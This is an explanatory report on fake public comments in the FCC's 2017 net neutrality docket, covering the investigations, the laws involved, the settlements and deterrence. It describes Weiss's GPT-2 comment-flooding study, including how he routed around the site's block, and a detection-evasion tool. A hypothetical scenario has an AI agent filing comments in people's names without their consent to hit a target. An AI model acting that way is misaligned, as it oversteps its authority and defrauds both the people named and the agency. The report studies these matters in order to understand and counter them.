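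The FCC's general counsel, Tom Johnson, gave several reasons for refusing to turn over the records, according to Multichannel News' *FCC Won't Turn Over Documents to N.Y. Attorney General*. He said the agency weighed the substance of comments and not their number, so the fakes had not affected its review, and that a state had no authority to investigate a federal rulemaking. He also said the records would reveal how the FCC protected its comment system, and that separating legitimate commenters' internet addresses from the rest would be unduly burdensome, if not impossible. Johnson's first point fairly describes how rulemaking works, but it didn't answer Schneiderman, who was investigating the use of New Yorkers' names, not the soundness of the rule. Rosenworcel said the FCC was telling victims of identity theft that it would not help them.

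Journalists had no more success at first. The FCC denied BuzzFeed News' request for logs and then its appeal. The New York Times requested logs in June 2017, negotiated for thirteen months over what the FCC would release, and sued in September 2018. The FCC initially argued that it would have to create new records, but dropped that argument when it found a log containing the information. It then argued that disclosure would harm people's privacy, because advertisers can combine IP addresses with other data to build detailed profiles of them.

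The FCC's best argument was privacy. Judge Lorna Schofield (2020), in *The New York Times Company v. The Federal Communications Commission*, called the privacy question "extremely close" but ruled for the newspaper on 30 April. She held that the public had a strong interest in knowing whether fraud had corrupted the process, and noted that commenters had already agreed to publish their names and addresses. The FCC also argued that extracting the entries would be burdensome and the results unreliable. Schofield found that it had not shown the burden to be unreasonable, and that more than 99 percent of the comments in the period were about net neutrality anyway. The FCC appealed, then dropped the appeal in September 2020, more than three years after the newspaper's first request and almost three years after the repeal.

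New York worked around the refusal by going to the private companies. In October 2018 the attorney general's office issued 14 subpoenas to trade associations, advocacy groups and contractors on both sides of the debate. By then investigators suspected that as many as 9.53 million comments had used stolen identities. The investigation uncovered the industry emails and the chain of subcontractors described in the previous section. Investigators can use a subpoena to find out what a vendor did, or failed to do, to obtain people's consent, which they can't learn by analyzing the docket.

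### Asking the commenters

The most direct method is to write to presumed commenters and ask whether they sent the comments. Kao tried it in December 2017 with Startup Policy Lab, a San Francisco organisation, and published early results in HackerNoon's *We are uncovering more fake pro-repeal net neutrality comments*, warning that they came without a written methodology. A California air district later did the same with some of its own commenters. GAO made the largest attempt, and began emailing more than 10,000 presumed commenters in June 2019 (GAO, 2019).

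The survey results, which GAO published in September 2021, cover ten agencies and rulemakings that took comments from 2013 to 2017. Depending on the agency, an estimated 48 to 87 percent of commenters with email addresses confirmed sending their comments, and 5 to 30 percent said they had not. The margin of error was at most 9 percentage points. For the net neutrality docket, 63 percent confirmed sending their comments, 24 percent denied sending them, and about 13 percent could not remember, according to GAO's *Public Comments In Federal Rulemaking* (2021), a podcast with Seto Bagdoyan, who directed the work.

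These percentages describe the people who replied to GAO's survey, as FedScoop's *Senators call for new measures to validate online comments on agency proposals* makes clear, and can't be used as the share of comments that are fake. GAO could survey only people whose comments included an email address, and at eight of the ten agencies most comments had none. Many people also don't answer emails from a government auditor about something they may have written years before. The margin of error accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for differences between those who replied and those who didn't.

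New York concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in the net neutrality docket were fake, or about 80 percent, compared with 24 percent in GAO's survey. Invented people can't answer a survey, which explains part of the gap. But excluding the 9.3 million comments under invented names leaves about 12.7 million, and 8.5 million of those, or two-thirds, used real people's names without consent. The rest of the gap probably comes from who replied. People who wrote to the FCC had a reason to answer, while people who had never heard of the docket were likely to take the email for spam. Kao had already noticed a "huge discrepancy in response rates" between campaigns. GAO's 24 percent is best read as evidence that false attribution was common, though it probably underestimates how common.

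### What changes when every letter is different

Software can now write a million letters that share no template. That affects the methods used in 2017 very unevenly:

| Evidence | How investigators used it | Effect of varied machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Counting duplicates, clustering | Severe |
| Names and contact details | Complaints, breach matching, reused lists, surveys | None if the names are stolen |
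| Upload records | Account names, file names, server logs | Little, unless the sender also hides the source |
| Money | Subpoenas to funders and vendors | None where a client pays for names |

A chatbot doesn't supply real people's names, so a client who wants them still has to get them elsewhere, probably from a vendor whose invoices investigators can subpoena. Comments filed under invented names are harder to trace. The student who filed 7.7 million comments had no vendors to subpoena, and investigators never identified the source of another 1.6 million. In such cases they depend heavily on upload records and on repetition in the comments, and better AI-generated text reduces that repetition.

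Max Weiss tested the wording problem in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how he further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 18,896 public comments about changes to Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. The comments came from 17 states, and he replaced the names of places and governors with Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 comments on Idaho's proposal to add work requirements. Weiss read 2,082 of them, kept the 1,001 that made the most sense and wrote a program to file them on Medicaid.gov over four days in October.

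Weiss's fake comments made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 comments in the docket. The site stopped accepting comments from his laptop after 897, so he sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt and had no further trouble. Several described invented personal experience, such as 35 years as a social worker. Weiss told the agency what he had done as soon as the comment period closed and withdrew all of them. He estimated that filing them cost under $100.

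Weiss then asked 108 people to sort a sample of real and generated comments, after a screening test to make sure they understood the task. They were right 49.63 percent of the time, no better than chance. Most tended to answer "human", and the group recognised 31 percent of the generated comments and 67 percent of the real ones. They averaged 13.5 seconds per comment, and Weiss had already discarded the half of the generated comments that read badly. A careful official might therefore have done somewhat better on unfiltered text.

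The experiment tested whether people, not software, could spot the fakes. Two of the generated comments that Weiss printed as examples begin with the same sentence, about a waiver "which has problems as it is currently written", and a duplicate search would have found the repetition. Current models repeat themselves much less than GPT-2 did, and anyone can ask one to write a thousand letters as if from a thousand different people.

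The obvious replacement for clustering is software that claims to recognise machine-written text. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), a guide for scientists who run online studies, warns that some of these detectors often flag human writing by mistake, especially when it is formulaic.

 

Public comments are very formulaic. They open by thanking the agency for the opportunity to comment, and many borrow sentences from an advocacy group's suggested text. People in Weiss's test also often mistook real comments for a bot's because of typos, capital letters or a leftover "[Insert Comment Here]". Detection tools are easy to evade, too. Undetectable.ai, a product listed in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), offers detection but is mainly marketed as a way to rewrite text so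 that detectors miss it.

Detectors may be more useful for measuring a trend than for judging a single letter. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), researchers ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on more than 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese government and party sources. Their baseline was documents from 2021, before chatbots were common. The highest-scoring American source, the army journal *Military Review*, scored 0.10 (uncertainty range 0.04 to 0.17). Federal Register documents about AI showed no sign of machine writing. The researchers did not test public comments, but an agency could use the same design, running a detector on its dockets from before 2022 to learn how often the detector wrongly flags ordinary form letters.

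Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a comment was filed in a stolen name, which is what New York investigated. Most of the 2017 comments in stolen names used statements that a person had written, so the detector would have passed them. It would also flag a letter that a rancher had drafted with a chatbot, read and signed, which is not fake in the sense used here.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to sort comments. They would group comments by the issues they raise, count form letters as a sign of public interest but not as independent evidence, and flag near-duplicates that one organisation has generated with AI. Grouping by issue would work regardless of who wrote the comments, but flagging near-duplicates requires an agency to know that they came from one organisation. If the wording no longer shows this, the agency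 needs reliable names or upload records, and most agencies check neither.

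## Which laws applied, and to whom

In 2017 no American statute dealt specifically with fake public comments, so prosecutors had to use laws against deceiving consumers, identity theft and lying to federal officials. These laws differ in the victim and state of mind they require, so the choice of law largely determined whom prosecutors could pursue. New York and Colorado mainly treated the fakes as business fraud, in which marketing firms lied about consent. That approach caught six vendors, but not the companies that paid for the campaign or the student who made up 7.7 million commenters.

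### A false claim of consent

New York's attorney general can use two civil statutes against dishonest businesses. Section 349 of the General Business Law forbids deceptive business practices. The state must show that the conduct was directed at consumers and would mislead a reasonable person about something important. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general sue a business for repeated fraud or illegality, including violations of other laws. Faegre Drinker's *State AG Updates* (2023) describes a typical case, against the gun-parts maker Mean Arms, in which the state alleged persistent illegal conduct based on deceptive practices and false advertising.

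Under both statutes the state has to prove its case only by the greater weight of the evidence, and does not have to prove that the firm meant to deceive anyone or that a consumer lost money. Courts can order penalties and disgorgement, the repayment of money earned through unlawful conduct. The settlements over the fake comments required both, so New York very probably relied on these statutes.

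The Colorado Attorney General accused Ifficient of "deceptive and unfair conduct" without citing a section. The wording comes from the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which at the time generally required proof that a firm knew its statement was false. This may be why the Attorney General stressed in the announcement that Ifficient knew it was receiving names without consent. In 2019 Colorado's legislature extended the act to reckless misstatements.

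LCX and Lead ID were California companies. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the attorney general or a local district attorney can enforce it without proving intent.

The lead generators deceived both consumers and their own clients. They used consumers' names for a purpose the consumers had never agreed to and charged clients for consent that nobody had given. Ifficient is the clearest example. It told its clients that people had consented, but their names came from unrelated campaigns, according to Troutman Pepper, a law firm that follows state enforcement.

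The big practical advantage of this theory was that the state did not have to prove that the comments misled the FCC or changed the rule. It therefore hardly mattered that the FCC thought New York should not investigate a federal rulemaking. The case depended on what a marketing firm had told its customers, which investigators could find in contracts and emails.

Oddly, the theory also makes the broadband industry's campaign one of the victims, because the campaign paid for genuine supporters and got copied names. Yet the industry still received millions of comments on its side of the docket, and the FCC adopted the repeal the industry wanted.

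### What the funders knew

Law & Crime reported that New York did not accuse the broadband companies or their lobbying firm of breaking state law, because it had no proof that they had "direct knowledge" of the vendors' fraud.

New York's consumer statutes don't require intent, but the funders did not collect the names or promise anyone that the commenters had consented. To hold one company responsible for another's lie, the state usually has to show that the liar was acting as the company's agent, or that the company knew of the fraud and substantially helped. New York courts generally require actual knowledge of the fraud, so warning signs that should have prompted questions are not enough. Agency was also difficult to argue because the lead generators were independent contractors, often hired by other contractors, and a company is not normally liable for an independent contractor's wrongdoing.

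The main argument against excusing the funders is that the campaign's organisers had plenty of warning. They "ignored several significant red flags as to the authenticity of the comments", according to the report's findings, as covered in Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The lobbying firm had discussed all of these red flags.

Courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that deliberate ignorance requires more than recklessness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

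The lobbying firm may well have met the first condition, but the second, deliberate avoidance, is harder to prove. Cancelling a planned check of the names or telling a vendor not to report problems would probably qualify, but continuing to pay without asking questions probably would not. The evidence against Broadband for America itself was weaker because investigators couldn't establish whether the lobbying firm had passed on all the warnings.

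New York's decision was therefore defensible, though "direct knowledge" sounds like a stricter test than the law requires. Prosecutors routinely use circumstantial evidence to prove what someone knew, and a more aggressive office might have taken the lobbying firm to court and argued that its emails were enough to prove knowledge.

Telemarketing law has a rule better suited to this situation, but no equivalent exists for people who help file fake comments. The federal Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids giving substantial assistance to a telemarketer when the helper "knows or consciously avoids knowing" about certain violations. In 2023, forty-nine state attorneys general sued Avid Telecom, a phone service provider, under this rule and other laws. They alleged that it had initiated, facilitated or transmitted more than 7.5 billion illegal robocalls, according to Faegre Drinker.

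The funders' secrecy was also legal. Techdirt's *Investigators, Reporters Close In On The Origins Of Those Fake Net Neutrality* (2019) notes that creating an illusion of public support is not itself illegal, though identity fraud is. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act does not require companies to report money spent only on urging the public to write to an agency.

Advocacy platforms, whose software drafts and sends messages in supporters' names, are in a similar position to funders. Gizmodo compared FCC submission logs with comments from 14 people who said someone had used their names without permission. In 12 cases, the comment arrived while CQ Roll Call, a news company with a separate advocacy business, was using its access key. A CQ executive said the company validated email addresses, removed duplicates and sometimes phoned people whose comments looked questionable. New York subpoenaed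 the company, but it was not among the six firms the state named. A platform that passes on a client's list in good faith has probably deceived no one, so a case against it would depend on what it knew about the list and what it had promised.

### Impersonation and identity theft

New York's investigators also considered criminal impersonation, according to Gizmodo. For the basic offence, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone impersonated another person and did something in that role with intent to gain a benefit, or to injure or defraud someone. New York's penal code defines a benefit as any gain or advantage, so filing a comment in a stolen name for a fee seems to fit.

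In *People v. Golb* (2014), criminal liability depended largely on intent. Raphael Golb had sent emails in the names of scholars who disagreed with his father about the origins of the Dead Sea Scrolls. According to The Advocate, New York's highest court held that it was not a crime to open email accounts in other people's names, or to send an email without the required intent to injure. The court found that Golb did intend to damage the scholars' reputations, and upheld some of his convictions. A vendor that files a comment under a stranger's name usually doesn't intend to harm that person, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the vendor's fee to show intent.

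Identity theft is a worse fit for fake comments. New York's offence generally requires the thief to obtain money, goods, services or credit in the victim's name, cause a financial loss, or commit another sufficiently serious crime. A false comment may distress the victim, but it does not usually cost them money.

California's online impersonation law applies to anyone who credibly impersonates "another actual person" without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone, according to a California Legislature analysis. It clearly doesn't cover invented people. If a comment used a real person's name, a prosecutor would have to show that filing it was meant to defraud the agency or someone else. The state's right-of-publicity law lets people sue over the use of their names in advertising or on merchandise, which doesn't include comments to a regulator.

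A newer California law, SB 1111 (GovBuddy, 2026), signed in September 2026, covers digital replicas, which are computer-made imitations of a person's voice or likeness. It could apply if someone cloned a resident's voice to speak at a hearing by phone, but a typed letter with a stolen name on it is not a digital replica.

New York's attorney general has no general power to prosecute crimes and usually needs a referral from the governor or a state agency. A civil settlement was easier to reach and required less proof.

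### Lying to a federal agency

Politicians and campaigners most often cited Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a felony to lie to the government. Consumerist's *FCC Has No Interest In Figuring Out Who Filed Fake Anti-Neutrality Comments* (2017) reported that Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, had asked the Justice Department and the FBI to investigate. FCC commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel cited the section by number in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Seeks Wider Investigation of Fake Comments*. At a congressional hearing about fake letters to the SEC, covered by the Jim Hamilton Blog (2020), Representative Katie Porter asked whether the lobbyists behind the letters could face legal action. A witness, Bartlett Naylor, testified that existing law punished the worst fabrications.

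According to Freccero (2023), a person commits the offence by knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement, or concealing a material fact, in a matter within federal jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

A comment in an FCC docket is clearly within federal jurisdiction, but one sent to a state or regional body, such as Southern California's air quality district, usually is not. The federal false-statements law also covers only some dealings with Congress, mainly administrative matters and official investigations, so it probably did not cover the half million fake letters that the broadband campaign sent to Congress. A vendor that copied names from a stolen database knew its comments were false, but prosecutors would also have to show that it knew its conduct was unlawful, because the Justice Department interprets the law's term "willfully" to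 require that knowledge.

The hardest question is whether fake comments are material. Scholars who studied them for the Administrative Conference of the United States doubted that they were material, because agencies say that mass comments don't affect their decisions. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the repeal, replied in ProMarket (2021) that agency specialists may ignore comment totals, but the political appointees above them and members of Congress care about public opinion.

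The Supreme Court's test favours Feld. A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the official decision or is capable of influencing it, so the government does not have to prove that it changed anyone's mind. The industry's emails would help a prosecutor because they show that executives wanted to give chairman Pai a large number to cite. The defence could reply that Pai had already made up his mind and only wanted support for his decision. It could also quote the FCC spokesperson who said that comments from the general public were "generally not substantive, so thus have no impact on a rulemaking".

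A single fake form letter among 22 million comments seems immaterial, but 8.5 million of them seem much less so, and it isn't clear whether a court would judge them individually or together. A fake letter from a rancher describing the condition of his grazing land would make a much stronger case for materiality, because an agency might rely on that description.

The scholars wrote in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) that mass, malattributed and computer-generated comments "have not been found to violate federal law". That describes a lack of cases, not a court ruling that the comments are legal. The Administrative Conference of the United States was less sceptical about prosecution. The recommendation it adopted accepts that falsely attributed comments may lead to prosecution. It also uses the term "falsely attributed" instead of the draft's "malattributed",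 which Feld had objected to as too mild for fraud.

Federal identity theft law covers the use of another person's name without authority, but only in connection with another crime. The aggravated version adds a mandatory two years in prison when someone misuses an identity while committing certain felonies, including violations of Section 1001. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited this to cases where the misuse is at the crux of the crime, as it would be with a falsely attributed comment. Several federal appeals courts have held that the law also protects the dead, which would include Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years before someone submitted a comment in his name urging the FCC to act. But if the false statement charge failed because the comments were immaterial, the identity theft charge based on it would also fail.

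Prosecutors could charge wire fraud without proving what influenced the FCC. The charge requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and in *Kelly v. United States* (2020) the Supreme Court held that a scheme to change a regulatory decision does not meet that requirement. The FCC therefore could not be the victim, but a client who paid for false consent records could. New York and Colorado used a similar theory, but wire fraud carries criminal penalties. A client would have to testify that it had paid for fake comments, and few trade groups would want to do that. Federal prosecutors have announced no such case over the 2017 docket.

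### Nobody paid for the invented people

All six firms that settled with New York had supplied real people's names. No authority has announced a penalty against the 19-year-old student whose software, according to the Federalist Society, generated most of the fake comments supporting net neutrality.

The laws that worked against the vendors fit the student badly. Nobody hired the student, so there was no client to deceive and no fee to repay. The invented commenters were not consumers, and the student was not running a business. Impersonation and identity theft laws generally apply only when someone impersonates a real person. Random name generators sometimes produce a real person's name, but the student would have had to know this to be liable.

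Administrative law offered little help either. GAO found that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require commenters to identify themselves, so using an invented name does not violate the Act. The FCC could not use its own ban on written misrepresentations, because that ban exempts rulemaking comments.

That leaves Section 1001, which covers "fictitious" statements as well as false ones and does not require an identifiable victim. Someone who files 7.7 million comments under different names is falsely telling the agency that 7.7 million people hold a view. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the false statements were material and made willfully, and persuade a jury to convict a teenager over comments that the FCC said it didn't count. The other 1.6 million comments under invented names had no known sender to charge.

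### What the First Amendment protects

The Constitution makes it difficult to ban fake comments in general terms. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a $100 fine against a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax. It held that people have a right to anonymous political speech and that a state worried about fraud should punish fraud directly. A law requiring every commenter to give a verified name would face a similar challenge. Someone who files one comment under a pen name has a good claim to protection, much stronger than that of someone who uses a thousand pen names to look like a thousand people.

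The Constitution also protects some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours. The defendant had lied about winning the Medal of Honor. The justices distinguished this from fraud and from lies to federal officials, which the government may punish. Two justices whose votes were needed for the result noted that valid laws against lying usually require some specific harm, often to an identifiable victim. Falsely attributed comments harm the people whose names they use, and the vendors also obtained money by lying. Fictitious identities do less visible harm, so a law against them would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if it covered only lies that could affect an official decision.

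The right to petition the government protects some campaigns that most people would call deceptive. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, and the firm made its material look like the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court disapproved of the tactics but held that antitrust law did not forbid them, partly because a different reading would have raised questions about the right to petition. This was only an interpretation of antitrust law, and the Court later held in *McDonald v. Smith* (1985) that the right does not excuse libel in a letter to the president. A company that hides its role in a campaign of genuine letters therefore has much more protection than one that forges letters.

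A New York court threw out Golb's harassment convictions because the statute was so broad that it violated the right to free speech, and the state had to rewrite the law.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) records similar concerns about a California bill against AI impersonation of the public. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, pointed out that Californians can speak at local government meetings under an alias. It argued that officials could not reliably tell which comments came from people without violating commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare a person to be an AI and ignore their request.

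### Five campaigns, from stolen names to AI agents

Suppose a trucking association pays a vendor $50,000 for 100,000 comments against a proposed federal limit on diesel emissions. The vendor could produce them in five ways, with different legal results:

| How the vendor gets the comments | Can the law reach the vendor? | Can it reach the association? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies real people's names without asking | Yes, for deceptive practices and possibly crimes | Only if it knew or deliberately avoided knowing |
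| Invents the people | Yes, if it told the association they were real | Possibly, for false statements, if it ordered the fakes |
| Asks real people to approve text written by AI | No | No |
| Gets real people to click "agree" without reading | Only if the page misled them | Very unlikely |
| Lets an AI agent file without anyone's approval | Possibly, if it misdescribed the service | Only if it knew |

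The first campaign repeats what the lead generators did in 2017. Even if the association knowingly takes part in the plan, the vendor is still liable because it deceived the people whose names it took, and the association is probably liable too.

When the commenters are invented, a vendor can be harder to prosecute under state law if the association knows they are invented. If the association believes it is buying real supporters, the vendor has cheated it much as Ifficient cheated its clients. If the association orders invented names, the vendor has not deceived its customer or used a real person's name, so state consumer law has no obvious victim. A prosecutor would then need to charge either of them under Section 1001, where materiality is hard to prove.

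Nobody is liable in the third campaign if people see the letter and agree to send it, because the law has never required people to write their own letters. An AI draft could still create legal trouble if it invented a history for the signer, such as thirty years of driving a truck. A signer who knowingly approves that is making a false statement, and a vendor that adds it after the signer has approved the letter may be liable for deceiving them.

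Whether the fourth campaign was legal depends on its web page. If the page says plainly that clicking will send a comment to a federal agency in the visitor's name, a person who clicks without reading it has still agreed. If that sentence is in tiny grey type below a gift card offer, the state can argue that the design would mislead a reasonable person. The FTC made a similar argument about Fluent's telemarketing leads when it called the company a consent farm. The association is unlikely to be liable unless it knew how the page worked.

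In the fifth campaign, supporters sign up once, and an AI agent then looks for new proposals and files comments in their names. If the supporters clearly agreed to this, the comments are probably not falsely attributed. But suppose the vendor tells the agent to reach 100,000 comments, and the agent adds names from an old customer list without anyone at the company noticing. A prosecutor could not easily show that anyone knowingly lied, which rules out most criminal charges and makes it hard to apply California's SB 1159, which forbids knowingly using AI to fake a person's contact with an agency. New York's deceptive practices law is more useful because it doesn't require intent. A vendor that had promised its customers that a real supporter had approved each comment could be liable even if it did not know what the agent had done.

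California's 2018 bot-disclosure law would not cover any of the five. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving them in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. A bot is an automated account for which a person produces none, or almost none, of the posts, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026). Rulemaking involves neither a sale nor an election, so the law would not apply to a bot that pretended to be a truck driver writing to a regulator, though it would apply to one that pretended to be a voter supporting a candidate for governor.

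## What the settlements cost and how long they took

The six marketing firms paid about $5 million in total. New York reached its first three settlements in May 2021, four years after its investigation began, and three more in May 2023. The FCC had repealed the net neutrality rules in December 2017, so every penalty came after the decision the fake comments had targeted.

### Six years from first complaints to last settlement

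On 21 November 2017, Eric Schneiderman said he had been investigating the fake comments for six months, according to Fortune's *New York Attorney General Investigating False ‘Net Neutrality’ Comments to FCC* (2017). That means his investigation began in about May 2017, weeks after the first comments arrived. The table measures each response lag, the time from a deceptive campaign to a given official act, from that month.

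| Date | Event | Months since May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | New York begins investigating | 0 |
| 14 December 2017 | FCC votes for repeal | 7 |
| 16 October 2018 | New York subpoenas 14 organisations | 17 |
| December 2018 | Reporters reveal FBI subpoenas | 19 |
| 6 May 2021 | Fluent, React2Media and Opt-Intelligence settle for $4.4 million | 48 |
| 10 May 2023 | LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient settle for $615,000 | 72 |

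The first penalties came 41 months after the FCC voted to repeal net neutrality, and the last came after 65 months. *FCC Votes to Adopt Internet Freedom Order* (2017), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that opponents of repeal had asked for the vote to be postponed because of the fake comments and that the FCC refused. A faster investigation probably wouldn't have changed the result. New York had seven months to investigate before the vote and no power to stop a federal agency from holding it. An early finding of fraud could at most have embarrassed the commissioners into delaying the vote, and they split along party lines on the repeal itself.

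The FCC caused some of the delay by refusing to share its server logs. New York then took almost a year after going public to subpoena the private companies. ABC News' *New York attorney general issues subpoenas* (2018) reported that Barbara Underwood, who had succeeded Schneiderman, promised at the time to "hold accountable those responsible". Letitia James, the third attorney general to run the case, took office a few months later.

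Fluent's filings show that it received New York's subpoena on 26 October 2018. By the end of 2020 it was negotiating a settlement and had set aside $3.7 million, which it told investors it believed would be the final penalty. It signed in May 2021, two and a half years after the subpoena, even though it said it was cooperating fully. It had paid the full sum by the end of June.

James said in 2021 that her office was still investigating others. The second round of settlements came two years later and brought in far less money. In 2019, BuzzFeed News had linked LCX's names to a data breach, publishing the main evidence against the company more than three years before LCX settled.

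### What each firm paid

The payments varied enormously in relation to the number of fakes:

| Firm | Payment | Fake FCC comments or responses | Payment per fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, together | About $700,000 | About 579,000 | $1.21 |
| Fluent | $3.7 million | About 4.8 million | 77 cents |
| LCX | $500,000 | 1.5 million | 33 cents |
| Ifficient | $85,000 | About 840,000 | 10 cents |
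| Lead ID | $30,000 | 1.5 million | 2 cents |

LCX and its principals owed $400,000 to New York and $100,000 to the San Diego District Attorney, according to Insurance Journal. Ifficient owed $63,750 to New York and $21,250 to Colorado. New York's share of the $615,000 was therefore $493,750.

LCX and Lead ID each fabricated 1.5 million responses, but LCX paid about 17 times as much. LCX had faked more comments in other campaigns, though not 17 times as many. The most likely explanation is ability to pay, because prosecutors often accept less from small firms that can't pay more. Both settlements also required the firms' principals to contribute, which matters when a company has few assets and its owners can start another.

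The payments per fake are overstated because the settlements also covered the firms' other campaigns. LCX paid about 21 cents per fake if its roughly 900,000 fakes in other federal dockets are counted, and Lead ID paid about 1.5 cents if its other campaigns are counted. Fluent also supplied 360,000 fake letters to Congress and shared responsibility with React2Media for millions of other fakes. If two million of those were Fluent's, it paid about 52 cents per fake.

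The six firms' settlements total about $5 million for at least 13 million fake comments, letters and signatures, or a little under 40 cents each. Part of that was disgorgement, so the punitive portion was smaller.

### Whether the firms noticed

Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine* criticized the second round as too lenient and complained that James had again failed to name the telecom companies that hired the firms. After the first round, campaigners quoted by Route Fifty wanted criminal charges against the people who made or paid for the fake comments. They said Congress should strengthen the law if existing statutes weren't enough.

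The critics are clearly right about the funders, who paid no penalty and got the repeal they wanted. Other companies paid the $5 million in settlements, which was only about $800,000 more than the industry had spent on the comment campaign.

Fluent's $3.7 million settlement was about 1.2 percent of its 2020 revenue of $310.7 million, but it exceeded the company's net income that year, $2.2 million. The settlement came to 77 cents per comment, more than the roughly 49 cents the industry paid on average, so Fluent probably lost money on the net neutrality job. Lead ID made money, before legal costs, if it earned more than two cents a name.

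The agreements also restricted the firms' future conduct. The 2021 agreements required all three firms to change how they run advocacy campaigns. Fluent signed an assurance of discontinuance, a formal promise that New York can accept instead of suing. If Fluent breaks that promise, state law treats the breach as initial proof that it violated the underlying statute, which would make a second case much easier to win. Colorado required Ifficient to prove every year for five years, until 2028, that it is complying with state law, according to the Colorado Attorney General. The firm has to show the state its records even if nobody files another complaint, though it has no new duty to behave honestly.

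Shepardson reported that Fluent said the terms would have "little impact" on how it served clients because it had already made most of the required changes. Fluent told investors the same in its annual report. The claim is plausible. The company said the practices at issue predated late 2018, when the subpoena arrived, so the investigation may have prompted the changes well before the fine.

Fluent's record in its main business is a reason for caution, though. The FTC's complaint over its telemarketing leads covered 2018 and 2019, including the year after Fluent says it cleaned up its advocacy work. Fluent (2024) disclosed that it agreed in 2023 to pay a $2.5 million penalty in that case. It also paid Pennsylvania $250,000 that year over leads that, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, included thousands of people on "Do Not Call" lists. Neither case involved public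 comments, so neither disproves Fluent's claim, but both concerned how it obtained and used people's consent.

The FTC order seems to have hurt Fluent more than New York's terms did. Fluent reported that the changes it made under the order reduced its revenue and margins in 2023. Conduct terms can be expensive for a company when they apply to its main business, but political advocacy was a sideline for Fluent.

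### When faking a comment pays

A vendor that fabricates consent saves the cost of finding a willing person. It also runs some risk of a penalty. Suppose the saving per comment is *s*, the penalty per comment is *F* and the chance of having to pay it is *p*. Fabrication pays unless

*p* × *F* > *s*.

With a 10 percent chance of a 50-cent penalty, for instance, the expected cost is 5 cents per comment, so a vendor that saves 20 cents a comment by skipping consent is still 15 cents ahead.

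No figure for *s* is public, but it can't exceed the vendor's fee, because an honest vendor would have turned the job down if recruiting a real supporter cost more than that. The industry paid about 49 cents per comment, including the intermediaries' cut, so the saving was probably well below that. The table uses savings of 10 cents and 25 cents to show how likely a penalty would have to be before honesty became cheaper.

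| Firm | Payment per fake | Chance needed, 10-cent saving | Chance needed, 25-cent saving | 25-cent saving, six-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 77 cents | 13% | 32% | 57% |
| LCX | 33 cents | 30% | 75% | Over 100% |
| Ifficient | 10 cents | 99% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| Lead ID | 2 cents | Over 100% | Over 100% | Over 100% |

"Over 100%" means the firm would save more than it paid in penalties even if it were certain to be caught. At the low saving of 10 cents, Fluent's penalty deters vendors if they expect to pay it at least about one time in eight. Lead ID's penalty doesn't deter them under either assumption.

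The last column allows for delay, because a firm that pays six years later has had the use of the money in the meantime. If it could earn or save 10 percent a year with that money, a dollar due in six years costs it only about 56 cents today. Over six years, Fluent's 77 cents shrinks to about 44 and LCX's 33 cents to about 19. Fluent settled after four years, however, which makes its penalty worth about 53 cents and the chance needed about 47 percent. Even at 5 percent interest, LCX's penalty would be worth slightly less than a 25-cent saving.

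The calculation leaves out legal fees, lost clients and years of management time, all of which make faking less attractive. The averages may also understate how much a small firm fears ruin. But the payments per fake are overstated for the reasons above, and a vendor in 2017 had no earlier fine to learn from. I would put more weight on the gap between firms than on any single percentage, because Fluent paid nearly 40 times as much per comment as Lead ID for the same conduct.

 

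### Inquiries with no public result

The remaining unknown is *p*. New York settled with six of the nine firms in the industry campaign, but that was the largest case on record, with millions of victims and national press coverage. Three smaller or parallel inquiries ended without a public result.

The Texas letters came first, in early 2017, when 32 legislators received 17,017 letters supporting private school subsidies. LCX supplied all of them. The Texas Tribune (2017) reported that Representative Drew Springer called more than two dozen of the supposed writers and found none who remembered sending one. Senator Kel Seliger's office learned that one of the 544 people named as writing to him had died the previous June. Springer also received a letter in the name of his predecessor, Rick Hardcastle, who opposed school vouchers.

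LCX's Tim Browning said he was "100 percent certain" that people in those districts had seen its advertisements, and that those who clicked on one then saw another that let them send a letter. Lawyers for Texans for Education Opportunity, which ran the campaign, told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin lawmaker asks DA to investigate claims of fradulent letter-writing campaign*) that someone had submitted Hardcastle's details at 4:04 p.m. on 7 February 2017, from an internet address associated with him. That would be a good defence if the records were reliable, but BuzzFeed News found implausible internet addresses elsewhere in the campaign's data.

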